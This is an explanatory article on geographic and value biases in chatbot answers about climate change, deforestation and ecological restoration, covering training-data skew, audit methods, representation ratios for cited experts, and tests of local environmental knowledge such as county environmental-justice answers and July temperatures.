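# Regional and value biases in chatbot answers about climate change and the environment

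## How chatbots produce environmental answers, and what bias in them means

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A chatbot is an LLM set up for conversation. Since about 2023, researchers have examined whether chatbots' answers about climate change, pollution and the loss of forests and wildlife lean towards certain countries, experts, culprits or remedies.

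The best models now answer most textbook climate questions correctly, but users mostly ask other kinds of questions. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, classified about 6,000 real climate queries to chatbots and found that only around a fifth were simple requests for facts. Many of the queries concerned policy or the energy transition, and users often wanted advice or help with writing.

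"Who is responsible for deforestation?" is a question of this open kind. Part of the answer is well established. *The European Union Deforestation Regulation* (2025), an economic study of how a European import rule affects Argentina, lists clearing forest to produce commodities among the most important causes. But when the commodity is soy, the grower, the trader, the lender, the government that licensed the farm and the buyer, who may live on another continent, could all be held responsible. A chatbot giving a short answer has to choose which of them to name, and several things influence that choice.

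### From training text to answer

Much of the text that LLMs train on comes from the web. Common Crawl, whose web archives many developers use, publishes page counts by internet domain. In its 2026 figures, European country domains hold 29.7% of pages, Asian ones 8.9%, South American ones 3.0% and African ones 0.6%. Germany's domain holds 4.4% and Brazil's 1.7%, although Brazil has about two and a half times as many people and most of the Amazon. These counts are only a rough guide to where pages come from, because about 45% of pages use .com or .net addresses, which don't indicate a country. Curated datasets may be even more lopsided. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 audit of text, speech and video collections in which South American material averaged under 0.2%. Outsiders can't check the mix of training data in current commercial models because, as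 *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out, developers have stopped disclosing it.

A model trained this way tends to reproduce the explanations that are common in its training text. If most pages about the Amazon come from countries that import its beef and soy, the model is likely to give the explanations that are common in those countries. The direction of the resulting bias is harder to say, because a European newspaper may blame Brazilian ranchers or European supermarkets, and counting pages by country doesn't show which.

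In the next stage, called post-training, developers use human or automated ratings to adjust the model so that it answers helpfully and in a chosen manner. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) labelled 5.6 million items from open datasets by whether they contained anything specific to a culture, such as a local custom, place or value. The share of items with such content was 65% in web text, 12% in a set of instructions for fine-tuning, 18% in a set used to align models with raters' preferences and under 1% in a set of reasoning exercises. Within scientific material, the share fell from 15% to about 1%, and then to 0.06% in the reasoning set. The method exaggerates the drop somewhat, because the researchers labelled whole documents from the web but only the users' prompts from the later sets, and their web sample drew heavily on smaller languages. Post-training data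 can also contain much more cultural content, as in a dataset written by a multilingual community of volunteers, where 68% of items had some.

Raters' preferences also shape a model's answers. Suppose a rater compares two drafts about deforestation, one that names a meat company and one that blames "a complex mix of factors". A rater who values caution will choose the second, and after many such choices the model will produce more answers like it.

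Each conversation also begins with the developer's standing instructions, which the user normally does not see. An instruction to present several perspectives is harmless on a question about the best use of a city park, but on the causes of global warming it can produce false balance, where two sides are presented as comparably supported even though the evidence strongly favours one. A case from 2025 shows how hard it is to trace such a slant to its source. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reported that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both answered yes when asked whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet. Grok 3, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called it a serious threat whose immediacy "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe". The climate scientist Andrew Dessler, who had tested such models for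 years, said that earlier versions of Grok had not answered like this. When asked about the change, Grok replied that xAI had taken steps to make it politically neutral. xAI did not comment, and a chatbot's account of its own design is weak evidence because it is also predicted text. The shift could have come from new instructions, new post-training, or the posts from Musk's social network X that Grok draws on.

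Many chatbots also fetch documents when asked a question and base the answer on them, which is known as retrieval. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, put questions about 1,901 news events in nine countries to three search engines and four LLMs with web search. When the user was in the country and wrote in the local language, an average of 41.3% of the news outlets that the search engines returned were domestic. The LLMs' shares were 3.6 percentage points (GPT-4o mini) to 11.6 points (Perplexity Sonar) lower. The events were general news, so the figures show only how retrieval could tilt an environmental answer. For example, if someone in Pará asks in Portuguese about a burning forest, a chatbot may rely more on foreign reporting than a search engine would.

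The last influence on an answer is the user. "Who is responsible for deforestation?" calls for an answer that names someone to blame, while "What causes deforestation?" can be answered with cattle and roads. Rewording a question can change the answer even when the logic stays the same. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) gave models ethical dilemmas in logically equivalent phrasings and collected 39,975 decisions, which often changed with the phrasing. Information a chatbot has stored about the user also affects its answers. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six models the same questions about the 2026 US midterm elections and the same search results, varying only a short note about the user. When the note recorded that the user liked a particular publisher, that publisher appeared among the first three cited sources 33 to 39 percentage points more often. Models also tend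 to agree with beliefs the user reveals, which is called sycophancy.

### Error, omission, framing and opinion

"Bias" covers several faults, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The simplest problem an answer can have is a factual error. *The European Union Deforestation Regulation* explains that the European Union's import rule bars goods from illegally cleared land and also from land that the producing country allowed its farmers to clear. A chatbot might wrongly state that the rule covers only goods from illegally cleared land.

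An answer can be biased by what it omits, even if every sentence in it is true. An answer about deforestation could correctly list ranchers, loggers and miners but never mention the firms that buy from them or the banks that lend to them. *An Automated LLM-based Pipeline for Asset-Level Database Creation to Assess Deforestation Impact* (2025) cites a 2024 assessment by the Forest 500 project, in which 30% of the companies had no public commitment on deforestation and 85% of financial institutions had no comprehensive policy. Readers rarely notice a gap in a fluent answer, and chatbots are good at writing fluently. *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026), describes a 2024 evaluation in which climate answers often scored higher for clarity, style and tone than for accuracy and completeness.

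An expressed opinion is a judgement in a model's output about what is good or what somebody ought to do, for example that a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost a hundred euros. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) asked models what a tonne should cost and what its economic cost is. Most models gave an economic cost at least as high as the price they said it should have. The researchers suggest that the word "should" brings in other considerations, such as trade-offs for society.

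Framing is the hardest of the four to define. Most studies of it draw on the work of the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", that is, more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, so as to promote a particular reading. He gave frames four functions: defining a problem, naming its causes, making a moral judgement and recommending remedies. A single sentence may perform several of these functions, and a text need not perform all four.

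Here are two invented answers to the deforestation question, both describing the same trade. The first reads, "Farming, mainly of cattle, soy and palm oil, causes most tropical deforestation. Governments can reduce it by enforcing forest law and helping farmers grow more on land already cleared." The second reads, "Demand for beef, soy and palm oil drives most tropical deforestation. Importing countries and banks can reduce it by refusing to buy from, or lend to, farms on newly cleared land."

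| Entman's function | The "farming" answer | The "demand" answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Land use in forest countries | Trade in goods from cleared land |
| Naming causes | Ranchers and growers | Buyers and lenders |
| Judging | Implied: farmers break the law and governments let them | Implied: buyers share the guilt |
| Recommending remedies | Enforcement and higher yields | Refusing goods and loans |

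Entman held that what a frame leaves out may guide an audience as much as what it includes. His best-known example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on a disease expected to kill 600 people. When a programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72% of participants chose it over a gamble with the same expected result, but 22% did when the same programme was described as letting 400 die. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influences readers, who bring their own ideas. A study of chatbot answers alone therefore cannot show how the answers affect people.

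### Yardsticks

To call an answer biased is to compare it with something, and studies differ in what they choose.

Scientific assessments are the usual reference for matters of fact, especially the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Liu and colleagues found that the topics of the panel's latest full set of reports closely match those of the questions people ask. The reports help less with the moral question of who is responsible, because the panel's mandate does not include prescribing policy.

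Other studies compare models with public opinion. Kunkel and colleagues asked 31 models questions from a German government survey of 2,552 adults and measured how much the models' answers differed from the respondents'. The difference depends on which population the researchers choose, and it does not show who is right, since a majority can be mistaken.

A third reference is a distribution, either of people or of published research, and the two can conflict. Schäfer and colleagues cite a mapping of research on adaptation to climate change that found extensive evidence from richer countries and little from poorer ones. They also cite an analysis that found human-caused climate change already affects regions where about 85% of the world's population lives, though robust evidence of the human cause is more common for rich countries. An answer that drew on research in proportion to what exists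 would therefore under-represent much of humanity, while one that represented populations in proportion to their size would have to rely on limited evidence for many of them.

Finally, researchers can judge chatbot answers by a moral standard. According to *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise*, from the Australian science agency CSIRO, its researchers judged answers by environmental justice, which concerns who bears environmental harm, who benefits, and whose knowledge and voice count in decisions. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, the political scientist Hamish van der Ven faults chatbots for obscuring the accountability of powerful actors and for proposing solutions too cautious for the time available. Someone who thinks gradual reform works better might see no fault in the same answers.

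Whether the "farming" answer counts as biased depends on the standard used. A reader who checks it against scientific assessments will find nothing false. It could also reflect the research fairly, if most studies of forest loss concern those same commodities. It is plainly slanted by the standard of environmental justice, because it places both the cause and the remedy in the forest countries and leaves out foreign buyers and the people who live in the forest. It could match or depart from public opinion, depending on whether the survey took place in Brazil or in Belgium.

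### How an audit works

An audit asks a chatbot a fixed set of questions many times and analyses the answers, which can be compared because the questions stay the same. Van der Ven and his students, for example, asked four chatbots the same questions about each of nine environmental problems: what the problem is, what causes it, what its consequences are and what would solve it. These questions resemble Entman's scheme for analysing framing.

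One reply per question is not enough to audit a chatbot, because an LLM's output is partly random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely words are drawn. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the model gives "agriculture" 60%, "logging" 30% and "consumption" 10% after the words "The main cause is". A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, while 0.5 changes them to roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. At 0 the software always takes the most likely word, so an auditor would see only "agriculture", even though one user in ten would read "consumption" at a temperature of 1.

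Auditors have handled variation between repeated answers in different ways. Kunkel and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to keep answers stable, and measured an average variance of about 5% when they raised it to 0.1. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* instead collected 30 independent replies for each combination of model, scenario and phrasing. Repetition is becoming the only option for some newer models. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 rejects a temperature setting and that GPT-5 did not accept one through the connection used in the study.

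Researchers then have to turn the answers into data. In human coding, two or more people label each answer by written rules, such as whether it names a company as a cause. Their agreement is often measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Sahu and colleagues had three people label texts in seven language groups. Agreement on which place a text concerned was high in most groups, up to 0.94, but agreement on the kind of cultural content ranged from 0.24 to 0.57. Coding for "blame" or "justice" also requires interpretation, so a study that reports no agreement figure for these codes deserves caution.

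Word counts avoid disputes between coders and can pick up small shifts. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored climate answers for false balance on a coarse whole-number scale and found almost no change when the user sounded sceptical. But in the same kind of answers, the number of phrases asserting the scientific consensus roughly tripled for one model, Llama. Counts also have a weakness, which Entman raised when he complained of researchers who merely "tote up" positive and negative terms and ignore how prominent each one is. A tally of the word "Indigenous", for example, doesn't distinguish a passing mention in the last line from a paragraph on land rights.

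The results of even a careful audit apply only to the questions it includes. Liu and colleagues compared real queries with ClimaQA, a large climate test that LLMs generated from textbooks. They found that about 60% of the test's questions were fact look-ups, some 40 percentage points more than among real queries. A model could therefore score well on ClimaQA and still handle questions like "who should pay?" badly. Most audits also start a new conversation each time, without a regular user's chat history or stored preferences.

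### Why results date quickly

Developers replace models within months, faster than academic studies are published. Kerche and colleagues released their paper in November 2026, but its results came from a July 2024 version of GPT and an October 2024 version of Claude. Grok's change between versions shows that a newer model need not improve on every question, so a later model may or may not share an earlier one's slant.

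Hagar warns that the model name a researcher requests may not always refer to the same model. His auditing software therefore logs both the model requested and the model the provider reported. It can also run the experimental conditions in random order, so that an unannounced update partway through is not mistaken for an effect of those conditions. Many earlier studies lack these safeguards. Schäfer and colleagues found that climate studies differ in model version, prompts, temperature and whether they used the public app or a programming interface (API), and that researchers often report these details inconsistently. Models whose developers publish the files are easier to re-examine, because anyone who has kept a copy can ask it the same questions again. Kunkel and colleagues tested 31 models, 14 of which had published files. To retest the others, researchers depend on the company to keep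 the old version running.

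## Which countries and experts chatbots cite

Most of the evidence on which countries and experts chatbots cite in environmental answers comes from two audits of ChatGPT by Danilo Urzedo and colleagues at CSIRO. Both audits covered ecological restoration, the repair of damaged forests, wetlands, grasslands and other ecosystems. Restoration suits a test of geographic bias because much of the work is planned far from the universities that publish the most research on it. According to CSIRO, developing countries have made most of the official pledges to restore land.

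### Two audits of ChatGPT

In the first audit, ChatGPT was asked 30 questions about the knowledge behind restoration, the organisations involved and the techniques they use, each 1,000 times. CSIRO reports that more than two-thirds of the answers relied on male academics at universities in the United States. The answers described restoration in 145 countries, but only 7% of the evidence came from low- and lower-middle-income countries, and 2% from Indigenous and community projects. ChatGPT gave little information on South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, the Middle East and North Africa, Polynesia or Melanesia.

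ChatGPT named 265 organisations, mostly large and international ones. More than half were non-profits such as the World Wide Fund for Nature, which alone accounted for 9.8%. The restoration techniques it suggested also covered a narrow range. Trees made up almost 92% of the mentions of plant types, while grasslands, savannahs and drylands got little attention. Urzedo points out that most international restoration money goes to tree planting, so ChatGPT may have repeated the prevailing approach. He also warns that planting trees where forest does not naturally grow can degrade the soil and make water scarce.

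CSIRO's account identifies the model only as "ChatGPT". The second audit compared GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 between June and August 2023. The researchers asked each model 20 questions, 1,000 times each, through its programming interface, for a total of 40,000 answers. Ten questions were about experts and sources of information, and ten were about the organisations and communities with a stake in restoration.

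In one question, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to name the main experts in ecological restoration, with their affiliations and countries. They looked up the first 100 different names from each model's repeated answers. Experts based in the United States made up 73% of GPT-3.5's list and 57% of GPT-4's. Canada followed on GPT-3.5's list with 10%, and Australia with 7%. GPT-4 added experts from Germany, Ireland, Denmark, Belgium, Japan, India and Chile, among other countries, but the added countries together made up only 9% of its list.

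Male academics made up 46% of GPT-4's experts, and neither list included a non-binary person. The 46% figure covers only academics, so it does not show what share of all the experts were men. It is also hard to reconcile with the first audit, in which male academics from the United States alone accounted for more than two-thirds of answers, probably because the two audits counted different things.

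It is uncertain how much of an improvement the fall from 73% to 57% represents. If the two lists were random samples of 100 experts each, the 16-point drop would have a margin of error of about 13 points. GPT-4 also invented fewer people (the researchers report that accuracy improved by 32.8%), so part of the drop could come from it inventing fewer Americans. And because the lists contain each name once, somebody GPT-4 named in nearly every answer counts the same as somebody it named once in a thousand. A user who asks once sees only a handful of names, most of them the frequent ones. If those are mainly American, the user's list will be more American than the 57% suggests.

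GPT-4 improved less on the range of countries it mentioned than on the experts it listed. It mentioned countries 1.5 times as often as GPT-3.5 did, adding 33 that GPT-3.5 had never mentioned and dropping four. Yet the most-mentioned 8% of countries received 75.5% of all mentions in GPT-4's answers, slightly more than the 72.2% in GPT-3.5's. If the total was close to the first audit's 145 countries, that 8% is about a dozen. GPT-4's answers were longer and more detailed, so they had room for countries such as Chile or India without mentioning the dominant countries any less.

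According to the body of the second audit, high-income and upper-middle-income countries together supplied at least 88% of GPT-4's evidence. The abstract wrongly attributes the 88%, the audit's best-known figure, to high-income countries alone. The difference matters because the upper-middle-income group includes Brazil, China, Mexico and South Africa, which people usually count as part of the Global South. The high-income share for GPT-4 is probably between about 76% and 88%, since the paper describes the dominant 8% of countries as high-income, and these accounted for 75.5% of mentions.

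According to the abstract, low-income countries accounted for 2% and Indigenous organisations for 10%. The 10% does not show an improvement on the first audit's 2%, which concerns restoration projects rather than organisations. Within the second audit, the share of Indigenous groups rose only slightly from one model to the next. Government agencies were the most frequently mentioned type of organisation in both models' answers, and most of the agencies described were North American, such as the US Forest Service. Van der Ven's audit of nine environmental problems also found that chatbot answers neglected Indigenous knowledge.

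### The representation ratio

Whether 57% is too high depends on what the American share ought to be. One way to compare is to divide a country's share of the named experts by its share of some reference group. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal, 2 means the country's share of the named experts is twice its share of the reference group, and 0.5 means it is half.

The obvious comparison is with population. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people but accounts for 57% of GPT-4's list, a ratio of 13.6.

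Published research is a fairer reference than population for a question about expertise, because restoration experts are unlikely to be spread across the world in the same way as people in general. In *Progress of Ecological Restoration Research Based on Bibliometric Analysis*, Wei, Song and colleagues (2022) collected 23,755 English-language papers published between 1990 and August 2022. They attribute 5,738 of these, or 24.2%, to the United States. (Their text says 19.1%, which does not match their own counts.) With 24.2% as the reference, the ratio for GPT-4 falls to 2.4.

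However, the question asked for the "main" experts, which could lead a model to name the most eminent ones. Researchers in the United States may well account for a larger share of eminent researchers than of all papers. We have no count of eminent restoration researchers by country, so the last row of the table uses a hypothetical US share of 50%.

| Reference group | US share of the group | Ratio, GPT-3.5-turbo (73%) | Ratio, GPT-4 (57%) |
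|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 4.2% | 17.4 | 13.6 |
| Restoration papers, share given in the text | 19.1% | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| Restoration papers, share from the counts | 24.2% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Most eminent researchers (hypothetical) | 50% | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The same list of 100 names therefore over-represents the United States almost fourteenfold or hardly at all, depending on the reference used. The right reference depends on what the user wants. A student looking for the standard authors in the field could accept the one in the last row. An official in Ghana who is planning to restore dry woodland needs people who know that kind of land, so the American share of papers or prizes is of little use to her. If the reference were the share of restoration pledges, most of which come from developing countries, the American ratio would probably be much higher than it is for papers.

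Published papers are also a flawed baseline for comparison. Wei and colleagues searched only Web of Science and kept only publications in English. They acknowledge that they left out other databases, including CNKI, which holds Chinese research. A fuller count would include more work in Chinese, Spanish and Portuguese, which would lower the American share and raise the ratio for papers above 2.4.

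Compared with the papers, the list's tilt is narrower than a general preference for rich countries. On GPT-3.5's list, Canada's ratio is about 3.1, close to the American one, but Australia's is only 1.2. Australian researchers also publish in English, so language alone cannot explain the North American excess, although seven Australian names are too few for an exact comparison. China published 5,662 of the papers, almost as many as the United States, and has the field's three most productive institutions, yet the audit's written breakdown of the experts' countries does not mention it. Some of the experts whose countries the breakdown leaves out may be Chinese, but their number could not be close to the American total.

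### Research is uneven before a chatbot reads it

A chatbot that copied the research literature perfectly would still favour rich countries. The best evidence for this comes from *Machine learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies*, in which Callaghan, Schleussner and colleagues (2021) used a language model to sort about 600,000 publications. They found roughly 100,000 relevant to the observed effects of climate change, such as shifts in harvests or deaths in hot weather. They then placed the studies on a grid of the world and marked the squares where they could attribute a trend in temperature or rainfall at least partly to human influence.

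In low-income countries, 23% of people live in areas with a human-influenced trend but fewer than five studies of its effects, compared with 3% in high-income countries. Only 17% of people in low-income countries live in areas with both such a trend and at least 20 studies, compared with 81% in high-income countries. Relative to population, Africa and Asia are the least studied continents.

Callaghan and colleagues conclude that climate change probably affects these areas too, but that scientists have studied them less closely. Some of the gaps are understandable, since few people live in Siberia or the Sahara and both are hard to reach. The problem is more serious in central Africa, where weather records and climate models are often too weak to detect a human influence on the local climate. Few researchers have studied the consequences of warming or changing rainfall there, so chatbots have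 few studies to cite.

The map records which places scientists study, not where they work. An American team's paper on drought in Mali counts as research about Mali. The study is therefore more relevant to which countries chatbots mention than to which experts they name. Research on AI and climate communication is lopsided too. Schäfer and colleagues note that it is mostly Western, with little evidence from the Global South. The restoration audits fit that description, since an Australian agency designed them.

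### Copying the imbalance or enlarging it

If chatbots only passed on the imbalance in research, the American ratio for papers would be close to 1. It was 3.0 for GPT-3.5 and 2.4 for GPT-4, which suggests that these models enlarged the imbalance. Urzedo attributes this to high-income countries owning large, openly accessible databases that technology companies use for training. That would explain why a model has more information about American restoration, though openly accessible Chinese papers in English should have benefited too.

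A low temperature setting could in principle also enlarge an imbalance. At a low temperature, a model nearly always picks the most likely name, so a name that is only modestly more common in the training text would appear in nearly every answer.

A test on newer models suggests this is not the main cause. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked 22 models to name experts in physics and varied the temperature between 0 and 2. Higher temperatures made the lists less consistent and less accurate but left their diversity largely unchanged. The researchers measured diversity by the gender and ethnicity that names suggest, so the result might differ for countries. Still, it indicates that the preference for certain people comes mainly from what the models have learned.

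The models may have learned to prefer fame. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) summarises an experiment by Algaba and colleagues in which LLMs that generated references reproduced human citation habits but leaned even more towards papers that were already heavily cited. The paper suggests that citation counts, prestigious journals and well-known institutions all leave traces in web text, and that a model may treat them as signs of relevance. Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in an earlier study also called *Whose Name Comes Up?*, found that models asked for physicists favoured highly cited and productive scholars, under-represented Asian scientists and covered a limited range of places.

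This would help explain why almost no Chinese names appear in the restoration audit. China's research output has grown recently, but reputations take decades to build. A model that favors the most-cited researchers will be slow to reflect changes in who does the research. It would also keep sending new readers to the same authors, who would then collect more citations.

By contrast, *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) asked three LLMs, including ChatGPT4 and the Chinese model GLM, to recommend academic papers, and found no statistically significant differences by gender, race or country between the recommended authors and the real record. All three models recommended slightly more authors from developing countries than the record contained, and they did not favour highly cited papers. The study suggests that developers may have trained the models to counter bias. A non-significant result can also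 mean that a sample was too small to reveal a difference, but the slight preference for authors from developing countries is the opposite of what the restoration audits found.

The difference in task may explain much of the conflict. A chatbot asked for papers on a topic can draw on thousands of titles, mostly by people who are not famous, whereas one asked for the main experts in a field is by definition being asked for famous people. If so, a chatbot is more likely to enlarge the imbalance when it names authorities than when it finds literature, and someone who wants a wider range of voices would do better to ask about a specific problem in a specific place. This explanation is still a guess, because no study has yet given the same model both kinds of request about the same environmental subject.

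### Newer models and web search

Nobody appears to have repeated the restoration counts on a model from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the American share has kept falling since GPT-4. *Examining preference in chatbot answers related to ecological restoration prescriptions* (Pape and Woodrich, 2026) also covers restoration, but it uses qualitative methods to study the treatments that chatbots prescribe. Studies of other subjects give some idea of what a retest might find.

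The largest of these studies, the third *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), varied the country of the person asking. The researchers sent 928,800 requests for names of scholars to 43 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The requests covered six disciplines, of which biology is the closest to restoration. Each prompt gave the model a role, such as a doctoral student looking for an adviser, and placed that person in Canada, Ecuador, Germany, Japan or South Africa. The researchers checked the names against a database of 6.7 million scholars.

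The country stated in the prompt strongly affected how diverse the lists were, while the prompt's role and language had almost no effect. Prompts set in Japan produced accurate lists dominated by highly productive researchers, and prompts set in South Africa produced less accurate ones. The question about experts in the restoration audits named no country, so the 57% describes what GPT-4 offered by default. A South African user can avoid the American default by saying where she is, but the names she gets are then less likely to be right. Chatbots also make related errors about the environment of particular places.

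The developer's choices also matter. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that AI assistants recommend American companies and other entities too often, though the Chinese model DeepSeek has a weaker bias. The study attributes the bias mainly to English-language, American-centred training data, which may lead models to confuse online visibility with importance. It concludes from DeepSeek's results that different development methods can reduce the bias. However, the study examined consumer recommendations, and a chatbot that favours American brands may not favour American ecologists.

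Web search lets a model look up experts instead of relying on names learned in training, but the evidence so far suggests that it does not make the results more representative. Espín-Noboa and Méndez gave Gemini 2.5 models web search in tests between December 2025 and January 2026. The models' lists of physicists became more accurate but less diverse, and they matched the make-up of the profession less well. Search engines rank pages partly by prominence, so a search can replace an invented name with a real one and still favour people who are already well known.

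Search results also depend on how much a country has put online. In tests of Latin American news by Kerche and colleagues, Brazil and Argentina were the only countries for which every search engine and chatbot drew more than half of its news sources from domestic outlets. Across the nine countries tested, the domestic share generally rose with the number of websites registered under the country's own domain. But GPT-4o mini returned more domestic news than Google did for Peru and El Salvador, so a retrieval system can be set up to find more local material where it exists. Haiti has a small web presence, so any system may find little local material about a restoration project there.

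## How much chatbots know about local environments

A chatbot can be right about global warming and still give a vague or wrong answer about a particular district. Many texts state how much the planet has warmed, and they largely agree, so a model's training data repeats much the same figure. There may be very few texts about the air or water of one rural district. When a user asks about such a place, the model still produces likely words, based on what people write about places in general, for example that farms can pollute rivers or that poorer residents suffer most. Such statements are often true, but they are not specific to the district.

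Researchers call facts that few texts mention the "long tail" of knowledge. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that models recall things and events that matter in the Global North with high accuracy, but omit or invent comparable ones from regions with less text. *Alignment Debt* cites mapping studies that show the same imbalance in Wikipedia, where North America and Western Europe have a large share of the articles tied to a location, while much of Africa has few.

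Chatbots also have gaps in what they know about places within rich countries. *CARTE* (2026), a general test of what models know about France, found that models did better on the capital region and on national matters than on the other regions. The regions ranked in the same order for three families of models, which the researchers take as a sign that the order comes from the training text. Agriculture and local produce were among the topics the models knew least about.

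### Environmental justice in 3,108 US counties

The main test of local environmental knowledge dates from 2023. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Exploring the limitations in how ChatGPT introduces environmental justice issues*, asked GPT-4 about environmental justice in each of the 3,108 counties of the contiguous United States. The answers gave a sound general overview, including that pollution falls more heavily on low-income communities and people of colour, but they contained local information for only 515 counties, or 17%.

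According to Virginia Tech's *Researchers use environmental justice questions to reveal geographic biases in ChatGPT* (2023), over 90% of the population of Idaho and New Hampshire lived in counties for which ChatGPT gave only general answers, compared with under 1% in California and Delaware. The 17% of counties that got specific answers tend to be populous, so counting counties makes the gap look larger than counting people would.

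The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how each characteristic of a county changed the odds of a specific answer when the others stayed the same. Counties with lower population density, lower incomes and a higher percentage of white residents were less likely to get a specific answer. The first two results fit the idea that less is written about poor, rural places. The third may reflect the topic, since writing on environmental justice in the United States concentrates on communities of colour. A question about water quality or flooding might have produced a different map. New Hampshire is one of the richer states and is overwhelmingly white. Its largest county has about 30% of its people, so that county must have been among those with only general answers.

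Kim and colleagues classified each answer as either specific or not, but their abstract doesn't give the rule for deciding, which matters in borderline cases. If an answer names the county's main river but says only that farm runoff "may" pollute it, one coder could accept the river's name as local information, while another could require a documented problem. Specific answers can also be false. A general answer is not always a failure, because a county may have no documented pollution dispute for a chatbot to report. This may be true of Loving County, Texas, which had 83 residents. To determine whether a chatbot lacked local knowledge or had no dispute to report, researchers would need to check its answers against an independent list of local environmental disputes.

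### July temperatures across the world

Temperature is easier to check, because every place has a recorded value. In *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the average July air temperature between 1991 and 2020 at 15,395 points on land, spaced one degree of latitude and longitude apart. They gave the models the coordinates and, where available, the country, region and nearest city, but no web search, and asked for a single number. They repeated the question ten times per point and compared the average reply with ERA5, a widely used record that combines weather observations with a forecasting model to fill the gaps between stations.

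Their measure was the root-mean-square error (RMSE). If *m* is the model's answer for a point, *o* the temperature in ERA5 and *n* the number of points, then

RMSE = √[ Σ(*m* − *o*)² / *n* ]

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives large errors more weight because it squares them. Errors of 1, 1 and 7 °C average 3 °C, but their RMSE is 4.1 °C.

Most models had an RMSE between 3 and 6 °C. GPT-5 did best, with 3.49 °C, and its smallest version, GPT-5-nano, had 5.24 °C. A version of ClimateGPT, a model tuned on climate texts, did worst, with 10.20 °C. Training on such texts evidently does not teach a model the temperatures of particular places.

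The models reproduced the broad pattern of hot deserts and cold high latitudes. Their largest errors were in mountains and on the Greenland ice sheet, as GPT-5's results show.

| Height above sea level | Share of land points | GPT-5's RMSE | GPT-5's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 m | 60.5% | 1.9 °C | −0.1 °C |
| 500–1,000 m | 19.2% | 2.3 °C | +0.6 °C |
| 1,000–1,500 m | 10.3% | 3.1 °C | +1.5 °C |
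| 1,500–2,000 m | 3.9% | 5.2 °C | +3.8 °C |
| 2,000–2,500 m | 2.3% | 8.5 °C | +7.3 °C |
| 2,500–3,000 m | 1.4% | 11.7 °C | +10.6 °C |

Land above 1,500 m makes up a tenth of the points, but the reported figures imply that it produces about two-thirds of GPT-5's total squared error. Below that height, the model's RMSE is about 2.2 °C. The global RMSE of 3.49 °C also gives a lot of weight to the far north, because the researchers counted every grid point equally even though points lie closer together towards the poles. The error is probably well below 3.49 °C for a typical user, who lives neither at high elevation nor in the far north.

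Almost all of GPT-5's errors in the mountains are overestimates of temperature. One likely reason is that people live in valleys and write about them. The prompt may have made the errors worse by naming the nearest city, since a model that answered for the city instead of the slope above it would give too high a temperature. ERA5 could also be wrong in places. Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*, point out that measurements constrain it less where weather stations are sparse, and they cite systematic temperature errors in the Ethiopian highlands. But ERA5's errors are unlikely to explain a gap of ten degrees.

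Some models were much less accurate without place names. The RMSE of GPT-5-mini rose from 3.68 to 5.57 °C, and that of Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, from 4.49 to 7.05 °C. Kuznetsov and colleagues put the average rise at 27%, but the 13 pairs of results in their table show an average rise of about 18%. Errors rose by 22% to 57% in six models and barely changed in the other seven, which had larger errors to begin with. The better models seem to have learned to connect the names of places with descriptions of their climate, which they could not do as well from coordinates.

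The models did much worse on local warming. The researchers asked how much the average July temperature at each point had changed between 1950–1974 and 2000–2024. GPT-5's answers averaged 0.96 °C, close to the 1.05 °C in ERA5. But they had almost no correlation with the actual pattern of change, so they were almost no help in telling which places had warmed more than others. Mistral-small-3.1 gave roughly 0.8 °C everywhere. A farmer who asked either model how much her district had warmed would in effect have received a figure for the whole world. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that temperatures are easier because people often describe a place's climate but rarely discuss its temperature trend outside scientific papers.

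### Poorer places and regional preferences

Neither of these tests shows a simple divide between rich and poor countries. Kuznetsov and colleagues broke their errors down by height, not income, and Greenland was among the worst areas. Most of the evidence that models give poorer places lower ratings comes from questions unrelated to the environment.

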